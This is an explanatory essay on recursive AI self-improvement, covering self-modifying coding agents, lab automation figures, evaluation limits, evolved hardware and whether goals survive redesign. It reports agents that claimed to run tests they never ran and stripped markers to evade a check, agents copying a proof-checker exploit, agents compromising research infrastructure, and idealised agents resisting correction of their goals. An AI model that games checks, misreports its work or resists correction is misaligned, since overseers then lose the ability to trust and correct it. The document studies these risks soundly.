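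Saved work can also become training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which taught itself chess, shogi and Go, is a clear example. It played against itself, searched many moves ahead at each turn, and then trained its network to pick the moves the search had found. The next search started from better guesses and found even better moves, although the network's design stayed the same.

Language models can go through a similar loop in mathematics and programming. A model attempts a problem many times, a program throws out the wrong answers, and the next round of training uses the rest. In Absolute Zero, a system that Liu and colleagues describe, the model also writes its own practice problems and checks the solutions by running code. Genewein and colleagues report that later training stages, which often rely on AI-generated tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use at least as much compute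 as general training on text.

Checking AI-generated training data is essential. When researchers trained models repeatedly on their own unfiltered output, performance levelled off and then got worse, an effect known as model collapse. People decide which skills are worth training, and what counts as a good answer when no program can check it.

### Division of labour

AI companies already run many agents at once. Soni (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports for Reuters that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. OpenAI's researchers often have four or more agents running at once, and some of these agents start others.

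Most of this is a weak form of cooperative improvement. Genewein and colleagues point out that the "specialists" in a team of agents are often the same general model with different instructions. The team gains mainly from many copies working in parallel, and much less from any copy getting better at a particular job. A stronger form would require specialisation to save resources that the group then spends on specialising further. They think it is unclear whether this stronger form will ever matter much for AI.

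### A coding agent that edits itself

The Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, is a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are out of reach for almost any real program. Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). Their system works on a population of coding agents, each made up of a language model and a scaffold:

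1. The archive, a store of agents, starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. In each round, the system picks parents from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and agents that have had few offspring, but any agent has some chance.
3. A parent looks at the records of coding tasks that it failed, proposes a change to its own scaffold, and writes the new code.
4. The system tests the resulting agent on a set of coding tasks. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.
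5. The next round starts from the larger archive.

The archive keeps weaker agents because one of them may contain an idea that becomes useful only after later changes. Versions of the system that always built on the latest agent did much worse.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks from SWE-bench, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had developed better editing tools, better ways of handling long inputs, and a step in which the model reviews several attempted solutions.

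The Darwin Gödel Machine found better ways to use a fixed language model, so its results provide little evidence about whether a model can produce a more intelligent one. The gain is still large for a change to the scaffold alone.

Liu and colleagues offer a formula that helps to show how recursive the system was:

next version = improver(current version, feedback)

A self-improvement loop is recursive only if the improver, meaning whatever proposes, tests and selects the changes, also improves. Otherwise it is ordinary optimisation, however good the results. The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly recursive. Modifying a coding agent is itself a coding task, so an agent that becomes better at coding should also become better at modifying itself. But the agents could not change the fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

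### AlphaEvolve and the later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, improves programs other than itself. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program to score the results. Google's Gemini models suggest edits, the scoring program runs each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for the next suggestions.

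AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method that had followed from Volker Strassen's work in 1969. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and made an important calculation in the training of Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Since Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, this completed one round of self-improvement, although people chose the problem and approved the result. The gain was small, and if every round saved 1%, it would take about 70 rounds to make training twice as fast.

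The successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine are mostly attempts to improve the parts that it kept fixed. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by scoring agents on how well their descendants do, because a good coder may still be bad at producing better coders. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) has agents share experience across a group. The most ambitious of the 2026 systems is probably Hyperagents, by a team that again included Zhang. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable, and has produced gains in more than one field. In the formula's terms, the improver can now be improved too, which is close to what Good called type II learning in 1959.

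### What the laboratories report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, gives the most direct estimate of how far automation has gone. Claude, the company's model, led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. (Soni gives the earlier figure as 1% in March.) Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI, so the rise is more informative than the exact percentage. Claude can count as leading work that people also contribute to, and the company says that Claude is not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured. AI took part alongside people in more than 90% of the research.

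By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, up from less than one before June. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

An hour of agent time is worth less than an hour of a researcher's time. OpenAI reports that, among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that the agents completed successfully, more than half needed someone to step in at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. That alone proves little, since an important decision can fit into one sentence, but OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and decide which systems to scale up or release.

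Getting better at choosing what to do next would do most to close this gap. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

The 80% in that headline is easy to misread. In a post about an earlier claim that AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research argued that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive as a result. AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code, which raises AI's share of the total much more than it raises useful output.

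The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on staff interviews and about eleven weeks of internal data. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press article, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase was due to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster.

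An AI company can also speed up its research by buying chips and hiring people, so being twice as fast as last year doesn't mean being twice as fast as it would be without AI. In its August risk report, quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. That is well short of the eightfold jump that Davidson and Houlden take as their median for when AI does all the research.

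Tests on practical work are also a reason for some caution. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported in *Our latest work* that none of the six models it tried on its own tasks met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included the two models that led its general index of capabilities. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmark scores may not reflect how much AI automates in practice. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, adds that public knowledge of the subject depends almost entirely on patchy information that companies choose to release.

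### A loop can improve only what it can measure

Every loop described so far needs a way to tell a better version from a worse one. A chess program can be judged by the results of its games, and a coding agent by whether its code passes tests. Nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence, or for whether a research idea will prove important in three years. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem and consider it one of the most plausible reasons recursive self-improvement might stall.

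Part of the difficulty is statistical. Suppose a loop produces 1,000 versions of an agent, each of which would solve half of all possible tasks, and tests each version on 100 tasks. If luck affects each version separately, the best will score about 66%. The loop will keep that version and record a 16-point improvement, although the agent is no better. A larger test reduces the error but makes each round slower and more expensive.

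A second difficulty is that a loop can exploit flaws in the test. Some agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine reported running tests they had never run. The researchers then had the system try to reduce this behaviour, using a check that looked for special markers in the agents' records. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the check had nothing to find.

Agents in a group can copy such tricks from one another. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated mathematics conference at which agents had to prove harder and harder conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study thought that these objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach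 the experimenters. This makes AI monitors promising, but they also have to resist persuasion by the agents they watch.

Letting a model judge itself does not solve the problem. Huang and others (2024), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found that language models without outside feedback often fail to correct their own reasoning and sometimes make it worse. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 system, improves the judges along with the agents, holding the standard steady for a while before changing it. This may delay the point when a test becomes too easy, but someone still has to make sure that the judges are getting better at recognising good work and not just changing along with the agents.

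AI companies have the same trouble measuring their own progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would cross each limit only once they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* by publishing the same measure for Anthropic's models. He calls it an excellent research tool, but it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore make its models much better at AI research without changing this number.

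The Evaluation Problem helps explain why progress is so uneven across the layers. Testing a faster calculation takes seconds and testing a better scaffold takes hours, while testing a new training method may need an expensive run and a good deal of judgment. The problem would get worse if AI surpassed people, because people could no longer check its answers against their own. Genewein and colleagues suggest having AI generate new tests, or setting open-ended goals such as scientific progress. However, generated tests may still fail to measure general ability, and scientific discoveries are too rare to guide a fast self-improvement loop.

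### Has any system kept improving itself on its own?

El Louadi (2025) wrote in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that, as of the end of November 2025, no architecture had shown "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement", and that every experiment designed to test for it had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then stalled.

The second half of this was already wrong, because the Darwin Gödel Machine had appeared six months earlier and its best score had more than doubled over 80 rounds. El Louadi also argued that people define the search space, the measure of success and how new versions arise. The Darwin Gödel Machine had begun to change the last of these, since the agents that wrote its edits were products of earlier edits. Hyperagents has since taken this further. He is still right about the measure of success, which people still define in nearly all these systems.

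His economic evidence is weaker. He points out that annual spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion between 2020 and 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But the leading models were by then scoring around 90 out of 100, so a gain of 16 points was no longer possible.

The first half of his claim has held up better. No evidence made public by early December 2026 shows an AI improving itself over a long period, across many abilities, without people setting its direction. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that no deployed system has convincingly improved its own capacity for improvement in Yampolskiy's strong sense.

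But an intelligence explosion could begin with people still in the loop. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who in October 2025 described an intermediate stage of "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". The figures from 2026 fit this description well. Claude models help build later Claude models, which then do more of the work, and METR's assessment suggests that this has already sped up development.

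Humans also remain involved partly because companies choose to keep them involved. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure, and Kaplan writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. The lack of a fully autonomous loop therefore reflects both what companies permit and what their models can do.

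## Could an AI redesign itself beyond recognition?

An AI might be able to redesign itself beyond recognition, but so far only small parts of machines have changed that much. Automated search has produced circuits that the engineers who ran it cannot fully explain. No AI is known to have replaced its whole architecture with an unfamiliar one.

Good's phrase "out of all recognition" could mean two things. A design might be too complicated for people to understand, or it might be organised in a way that nobody who knew the earlier version would have predicted. Today's language models are already partly beyond understanding, since engineers can write down the architecture in a few pages but cannot say what most of the individual weights do. The argument for radical redesign is about organisation:

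1. Present AI designs reflect what human engineers can understand, afford and run on existing chips.
2. The space of workable designs is far larger than the part that fits those limits.
3. An AI designer would have different limits.
4. It would therefore choose designs from other parts of the space.
5. Each redesign starts from the last one, so the distance from the original keeps growing.

Step 1 is hard to dispute. The other steps are less secure.

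### How large is the space of possible designs?

In 1984 the philosopher Aaron Sloman published an essay called "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) takes up the same subject, treating every mind as software and proving that there are infinitely many. Those minds need not vary much, because two programs that differ only in one stored phone number would count as two minds.

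Sloman later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. He thought that different designs make different trade-offs for different niches, and that no single architecture was the right one. This gives some support to step 4, because a human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit inside a skull, while an AI in a data centre has neither restriction. But Sloman also expected both spaces to have many sharp breaks, so small changes might not lead from one good design to another.

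A huge space of possible designs can also make better ones hard to find. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, admits that we don't understand the space of possible thinking methods well, and sets out several views of how hard it would be to search. On the most pessimistic view, the space is so vast and the easy improvements run out so quickly that an AI gains only the logarithm of the work it puts in. A million units of work would then bring a gain of 6 (using base 10), and adding that gain to the original effort, for 1,000,006 units in total, would raise the result to only 6.000003.

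The same paper also gives an opposing argument from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence apparently did not need exponentially more searching. Yudkowsky calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", and human evolution is only one path through the space of possible designs. The size of that space makes unfamiliar designs possible, but it does not establish that a designer would find them or that they would be better.

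### A circuit that evolved on a chip

Better evidence comes from cases where a machine did the designing. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip made of cells that software could rewire, using only a ten-by-ten corner of them. The circuit had to tell a tone of 1,000 cycles per second from one of 10,000 by producing a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but the circuit had no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell reacted in a few nanoseconds, around 100,000 times too fast to time the tones directly, and many people thought the task impossible.

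A string of 1,800 bits specified each circuit, which allows about 10^542 configurations. The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second tones and scored how well the output separated them. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from mostly high-scoring parents, making an average of 2.7 random changes to each of those. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all. After about 4,100 generations, or roughly 200,000 tests, the best circuit seemed to do it perfectly.

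Thompson then froze cells at constant values to find which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. He suspected such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic fields. The chip's makers had intended its cells to switch cleanly between 0 and 1, but the evolved circuit used them as analogue components, with voltages that varied continuously.

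An engineer would have ruled this out from the start, because predicting such a circuit on paper would mean solving equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Engineers therefore split a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how the parts affect one another, and do the same at the next level up. Artificial evolution needed none of these restrictions because it only measured what each circuit did. Thompson thought the result probably took up much less silicon than a human design would, though he conceded that a genius might prove him wrong.

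The circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly only over a range of about 10°C, the range it had been exposed to while evolving. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, and the population needed another 100 generations to recover. Human design rules exist partly to prevent such failures, since a manufacturer needs every copy of a chip to work. Thompson planned to solve the problem by testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures, but did not know whether that would work.

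His experiment is good evidence that a search without human limits can find designs people would not consider. It is much weaker evidence about whole AI systems, because the circuit had only 100 cells and one simple task, and each test took five seconds. Even on this small problem, earlier attempts failed when the score depended only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, because partial successes got no credit.

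### Wireless chips that "look random shaped"

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton has used AI to design wireless chips for practical use. *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* explains that engineers usually begin with a layout of standard elements and then adjust it. According to Princeton University (2025), the group instead specifies what the circuit must do, and the AI works backwards to a design.

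The group published its results in *Nature Communications*, and The Engineer covered them in *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs*. The chips combine ordinary electronic circuits with electromagnetic structures such as antennas and signal splitters, and they are often more efficient than existing chips. Sengupta said the structures "look random shaped" and "Humans cannot really understand them". One reason is that the AI treats the whole chip as a single object and does not have to assemble it from elements that engineers already know, according to Live Science's *Humans cannot really understand them*.

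Sengupta's remark is easy to overstate. The engineers know what each structure is for, because they specified its behaviour in advance, but they lack a simple explanation of why its shape produces that behaviour. An unfamiliar design also need not be as fragile as Thompson's. FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* describes microwave devices, also designed backwards from requirements, that perform well despite small manufacturing variations.

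Most use of AI in chip design is more conventional. Even known components can be arranged on a chip in far too many ways for a program to try them all, according to the Kempner Institute's *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"*. Nvidia uses AI to arrange components, design arithmetic circuits and check finished designs. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* reports that the company also uses it to explore novel layouts, though a better layout can be valuable without being a new kind of chip.

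### What has automated search found in AI itself?

Searches that work on AI software have mostly recombined known parts. The table compares them with the two hardware cases.

| Search | What it could change | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson's circuit | Wiring and function of 100 cells | An unfamiliar mechanism |
| Princeton's wireless chips | Shape of electromagnetic structures | Unfamiliar shapes with familiar functions |
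| Neural architecture search | Arrangement of parts that people chose | New combinations of known parts |
| Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | Scaffold around a fixed language model | Techniques that programmers would recognise |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Marked sections of existing programs | A new way to multiply grids of numbers, and many small improvements |

Neither the Darwin Gödel Machine nor AlphaEvolve changed the architecture of its underlying language models. Genewein and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve as an example of AI finding solutions that go beyond its training data, but the multiplication method AlphaEvolve found was still a new way to do a familiar calculation.

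The unfamiliar results in the table came from searches that could alter fine physical detail and did not build on human designs. A language model, by contrast, learns to design things largely from human writing. An AI designer may therefore be much faster than a person and remember far more, but still use human concepts. This weakens step 3 of the argument.

Genewein and colleagues call this possibility the abstraction barrier. They imagine a present-day model trained on the usual amount of text, but with only the scientific knowledge available before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack the concepts of calculus and universal gravitation. This is a thought experiment, so it proves little. AI has already helped settle hard mathematical problems, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow,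 so a designer can evidently achieve a lot with existing concepts. Still, a new architecture might depend on an idea that nobody has written down. If so, an AI designer would probably need to run its own experiments, as Thompson's program did, and would learn more slowly than it could think.

### Why an AI might keep a familiar design

Even a designer without human habits would start from a world shaped by human choices. AI development is highly path dependent, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones easier than others.

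A new architecture usually cannot use the old weights, so someone has to train it from the beginning. This is becoming cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about threefold each year, while the amount of compute a dollar buys grows about 1.5 times. Together these make a given level of performance about 4.5 times cheaper each year, so matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.1 million three years later. But many of the algorithmic savings come from small adjustments to the existing architecture. A rival to the transformer has to compete with a version that has been tuned for years, possibly before anyone has tuned the rival at all.

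Chips add to this advantage. In large models, moving data between memory and processors can take longer than the calculations, so a design that moves data in an unusual pattern may run slowly on existing chips even if it needs less arithmetic. Some of the more radical ideas that Genewein and colleagues mention, such as analogue computing or networks whose units send brief pulses like brain cells, might need new kinds of chip before anyone could test them at full scale.

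The parts of an AI system also come to depend on one another. A model that has learned to use one set of tools may not adapt when the tools change. Liu and colleagues warn that changes made in different rounds can interfere with each other and make the system worse, and that a weakness may come from how several parts interact. This makes large changes risky. If a redesign replaces ten parts, and each replacement has an even chance of working, all ten will work only about once in a thousand attempts. When a redesign fails, the designer may not know which replacements caused the failure.

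Such dependence has kept ATP synthase, the molecular machine that makes most of a cell's chemical fuel, in essentially the same form in bacteria, plants and animals for about two billion years. So much else in the cell relies on it that almost any large change would be fatal.

These are good reasons to expect small steps, but many small steps can add up to a large change. Thompson's program changed only two or three bits in 1,800 at a time, and its 50 circuits had become closely related before their scores began to rise. Yet the final circuit was unlike anything an engineer would have drawn. An AI that changes only slightly from one version to the next could therefore become unrecognisable after thousands of versions, provided that each version works well enough to keep.

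### Could a capable designer pay the costs all at once?

Evolution cannot replace ATP synthase and everything that relies on it all at once, because every organism along the way has to survive. An engineer can build the replacement separately and keep the old system running until the new one is better. A sufficiently capable AI could design a new architecture together with the chips, training method and tools to suit it. Yudkowsky makes the general point that an AI may look for ways around whatever is slowing it down, unlike the uranium bricks in a nuclear pile, which do not push out the rod that is slowing their reaction.

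Discarding a model's weights may also lose less than it seems. The old model can generate answers, worked solutions and programs for a new model to train on, and much of what the old model had learned would then survive in a system organised quite differently. The new model might pick up the old one's concepts too, so that it resembles the old model more in how it thinks than in how it is built.

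This is a strong reply to the argument from accumulated investment, since cheap AI labour could reduce most of those costs. Cheap labour would help less with testing, because a new design might work well in small experiments and fail at full size, and testing a new chip has to wait until a factory makes it. An AI would also have little reason to risk a new design while small improvements to the current one still produced good gains. Genewein and colleagues expect radical shifts mainly when the present approach reaches a ceiling, and they note that much recent progress has come from adding components to the basic design without changing its core. A long run of small changes, with an occasional change of architecture when they stop helping, seems more likely than a single radical redesign, though the result could still be very different from the original.

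### What would any design still have to obey?

However strange a design became, the laws of physics and mathematics would still apply to it. Some of these limits allow definite predictions.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond. A processor that works in one-nanosecond steps therefore cannot receive data from farther away within a single step. A very fast system must either be compact or let its parts do a lot of work between exchanges of data, especially if they are at distant sites.

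Computation also needs energy. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10^−21 joules, so one watt can erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second. A design could get around this figure by running colder or erasing less, but any system that keeps erasing information needs a supply of energy and a way to get rid of heat.

Bremermann's limit, which comes from quantum physics and relativity, caps processing at about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. That is far faster than any existing computer, but even a computer with the mass of the Earth, running at that limit for the present age of the universe, would process fewer than 10^93 bits. This is small compared with the number of possible designs, since Thompson's hundred cells alone had 10^542 configurations.

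Even the most intelligent designer could not search a space like that by trying everything. It would have to rely on shortcuts, such as prior knowledge, rules of thumb and scores that reward partial success. Its final design would depend partly on those shortcuts and on its starting point, so two superintelligent designers might settle on different architectures. Both might aim for AIXI, a theoretical ideal that by one mathematical measure performs at least as well on average as any possible agent. But no computer can run AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues say the known methods for approximating it are still impractical.

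Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, which is known as the halting problem. For similar reasons, no general method can establish whether any given successor to an AI will behave as intended. An AI could still choose successors simple enough to check, but it would have to give up designs it could not verify, even if they might work better.

These limits leave most questions about an unknown design open. Genewein and colleagues point out that it is hard to determine from them whether a superintelligence could "cure" ageing or simulate a whole human brain. Limits based on a problem's difficulty often apply only to the worst cases, and a good approximation may be enough in practice. Someone who knew only the physics could predict that a very fast and powerful AI would use a lot of energy and keep its most closely linked parts near each other,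 but not whether it would contain anything like a neural network.

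## Would its goals survive the redesign?

An agent that plans ahead would usually want its goals to survive a redesign, but to preserve them it would have to understand both its own goals and a successor more capable than itself. Nobody has found a general way to do this.

### Why an agent would want to keep its goals

The standard argument, made by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that an agent deciding whether to change its goals would judge the change by its present goals. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagines a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. If someone tried to make it value checkers as well, it would resist because it would then play less chess. It would give no weight to the possibility that it would be content with its new goal after the change.

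The same reasoning implies that self-improvement is risky for the agent. A faster algorithm helps it for the rest of its existence, but Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, points out that a mistake in rewriting its goals would be catastrophic by its present standards. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything. If their designers left the goals implicit in complicated code, the systems would also want to spell them out for later versions.

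Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, lists three exceptions: a goal that refers to the agent's own stored goals, a goal that takes up too much memory, and a threat that becomes believable only if the agent comes to value revenge. He later added that a poor system might accept payment to promote someone's products, and that a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Omohundro regards the exceptions as rare, but threats and bargains might be fairly common if many AIs were competing.

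Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their example, an AI playing chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it reset its own utility function, so that every outcome scores the maximum of 1. Suppose that it now wins half its games, that a win scores 1, and that each game counts 10% less than the one before. Its expected total is 5 out of a possible 10. What it does about the bug depends on how it evaluates the future:

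- A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by whatever goal it will have then. The reset is worth 10, so it resets itself.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present goal but does not foresee that the reset will change how it plays. Both options look worth 5, so it might reset itself or not.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present goal and foresees that it would stop trying to win. If it would then win only one game in ten, the reset is worth 1, and it refuses.

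Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of the third kind, if it starts out choosing optimally, will only make changes that leave its actions equally good as judged by its original goal. This confirms Omohundro's argument in the case of an idealised agent. But the proof assumes that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do, and knowing that is the hardest part of a real redesign. This stability could also be bad for people. The same agent would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goal and wanted to correct it, and an agent meant to learn human values gradually might modify itself to stop learning.

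### A machine that has to prove each change

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite itself, was designed for this problem. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximise. Part of the program searches for proofs while the rest works on its task. The machine makes a rewrite only once it has proved that doing so now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Continuing to search leaves every later rewrite open, so the proof takes into account the option of waiting for something better. Zhang and colleagues note that one such theorem also covers changes to how changes are made, so the machine does not need a separate proof at every level.

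This guarantee depends on the axioms being true, and the machine has to pass up any improvement it cannot prove. Practical systems use tests instead, as Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues do in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*. A coding test can show that a descendant is better at fixing bugs, but it reveals little about whether the descendant would still pursue the same goals.

### Why a system cannot simply trust its own proofs

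Even an agent with perfect axioms would run into a problem when it considered a successor that reasons as it does. Let T be the agent's formal system, meaning its axioms and the rules for deriving theorems from them. Assume that T includes enough arithmetic to express statements about its own proofs. The agent takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe, and it is thinking of building a faster successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It might reason as follows:

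1. The successor's code shows that it will take an action only if T proves the action safe.
2. The agent cannot check all those actions in advance, because a successor whose every action it could predict would be no smarter than it is.
3. It therefore needs a general principle: if T proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.

T cannot provide this principle. In 1955 the mathematician Martin Löb proved that if T proves "if T can prove P, then P is true", for any statement P, then T also proves P itself. The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if T can prove L, then P is true". Arithmetic allows such self-referring sentences, and the argument then runs:

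1. Suppose that T can prove L. T can check that proof, so it can also prove "T can prove L". Combining this with the meaning of L, T can prove P.
2. T can follow the reasoning in step 1, so it proves "if T can prove L, then T can prove P".
3. Now assume that T also proves "if T can prove P, then P is true".
4. From steps 2 and 3, T proves "if T can prove L, then P is true".
5. That sentence is equivalent to L, so T has proved L.
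6. By step 1, T can therefore prove P.

Let P be "this action is safe". If the agent accepted the general principle, it could prove every action safe, including disastrous ones, so its proofs would be worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named this the Löbian obstacle in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

One way around the obstacle is to build a successor with weaker axioms. An agent can trust a successor that reasons in a system T if the agent's own system is T plus an axiom that T's proofs are reliable. But the successor lacks that axiom, so it can trust only a successor weaker than itself. An agent that starts with ten such axioms can approve ten generations, each able to prove less than the last. Starting with an infinite stack of axioms does not help, because every descending chain of such systems ends after finitely many steps.

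Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could approve successors built on the same pattern indefinitely, as identical tiles can cover a floor of any size. They found two partial solutions:

- In the first, the agents use an endless series of systems, each of which trusts the next on one condition. The condition for the nth system is that the number n does not encode a contradiction in set theory. Each system can check this for any particular number but cannot prove it for all numbers, which keeps the series from collapsing into a system that trusts itself. The price is that the first system proves that set theory is inconsistent, which almost no mathematician believes.
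- In the second, the axioms contain an unknown whole number k. If a successor proves an action safe for k steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for k − 1 steps, as long as k is above zero. People looking at the system from outside know that k can be as large as they like. The agent has no such knowledge, and it is unclear what k would represent to it.

These constructions show that the obstacle is not absolute, but neither gives a real agent a sensible set of beliefs. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares reviewed this line of work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), they argued that an agent has to reason about smarter successors in abstract terms, and that the usual theory of expected utility does not model this. They doubted that real agents would rely entirely on formal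 proofs, but thought proofs were the best model of abstract reasoning then available.

Other papers change what the machines are allowed to do or the logic they reason with. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) considers letting the successor prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. Both options lose much of the benefit of a redesign, so Weaver also proposes a weaker notion of correct reasoning that a system can apply to itself. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two replacements.

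Giving up certainty may help more. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators whose conclusions a later argument can overturn. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to these, and according to the paper, such an estimator could plausibly trust itself. People also trust their own judgment without proving it sound, and an AI could test a successor much as a company tests a new model.

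The Löbian obstacle is therefore much less of a barrier to an AI that accepts good evidence instead of proof. However, small errors build up over many redesigns. If each redesign has a 99% chance of preserving the goals, and the errors are independent, the goals will survive 100 redesigns only about 37% of the time.

### When the old concepts no longer fit

A successor could also inherit a goal word for word and be unable to tell what it means. Peter de Blanc called this an ontological crisis in 2011. An agent defines its utility function in terms of one model of the world, then adopts a more accurate model that lacks the old categories. It has to translate the goal into the new model's terms, and the old goal may not determine which translation is right.

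Medicine has faced a similar problem. Doctors once treated the permanent loss of heartbeat and breathing as death. Then ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working, and doctors could not use the old definition to decide whether such a patient was alive. An AI with the goal of preventing deaths would have had to choose a new definition, and two reasonable definitions could have led it to treat the same patient differently.

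De Blanc proposed looking for a mapping between the two models that matches states that behave alike. If pressing a button moves the agent from A to B in the old model and from X to Y in the new one, X is a plausible counterpart of A, and Y of B. The agent can then give each new state the value of its old counterpart. He described the method as ad hoc. It works only for a limited class of models and takes too much computation to be practical. It also matches states only by their behavior, and the agent may have valued them for some other reason.

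A radical redesign makes this problem worse. An AI that only learns more physics can at least compare its new concepts with its old ones, but a new architecture might not contain the old concepts at all.

### Might an AI refuse to improve itself?

If preserving goals is this hard, an AI might prefer to stay as it is. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) makes this case by applying the usual argument about AI risk to AIs themselves. People have reason to fear a more capable AI with different goals, and so does an AI considering building one. Good had considered a machine reluctant to be replaced, but he assumed it could safely improve itself instead.

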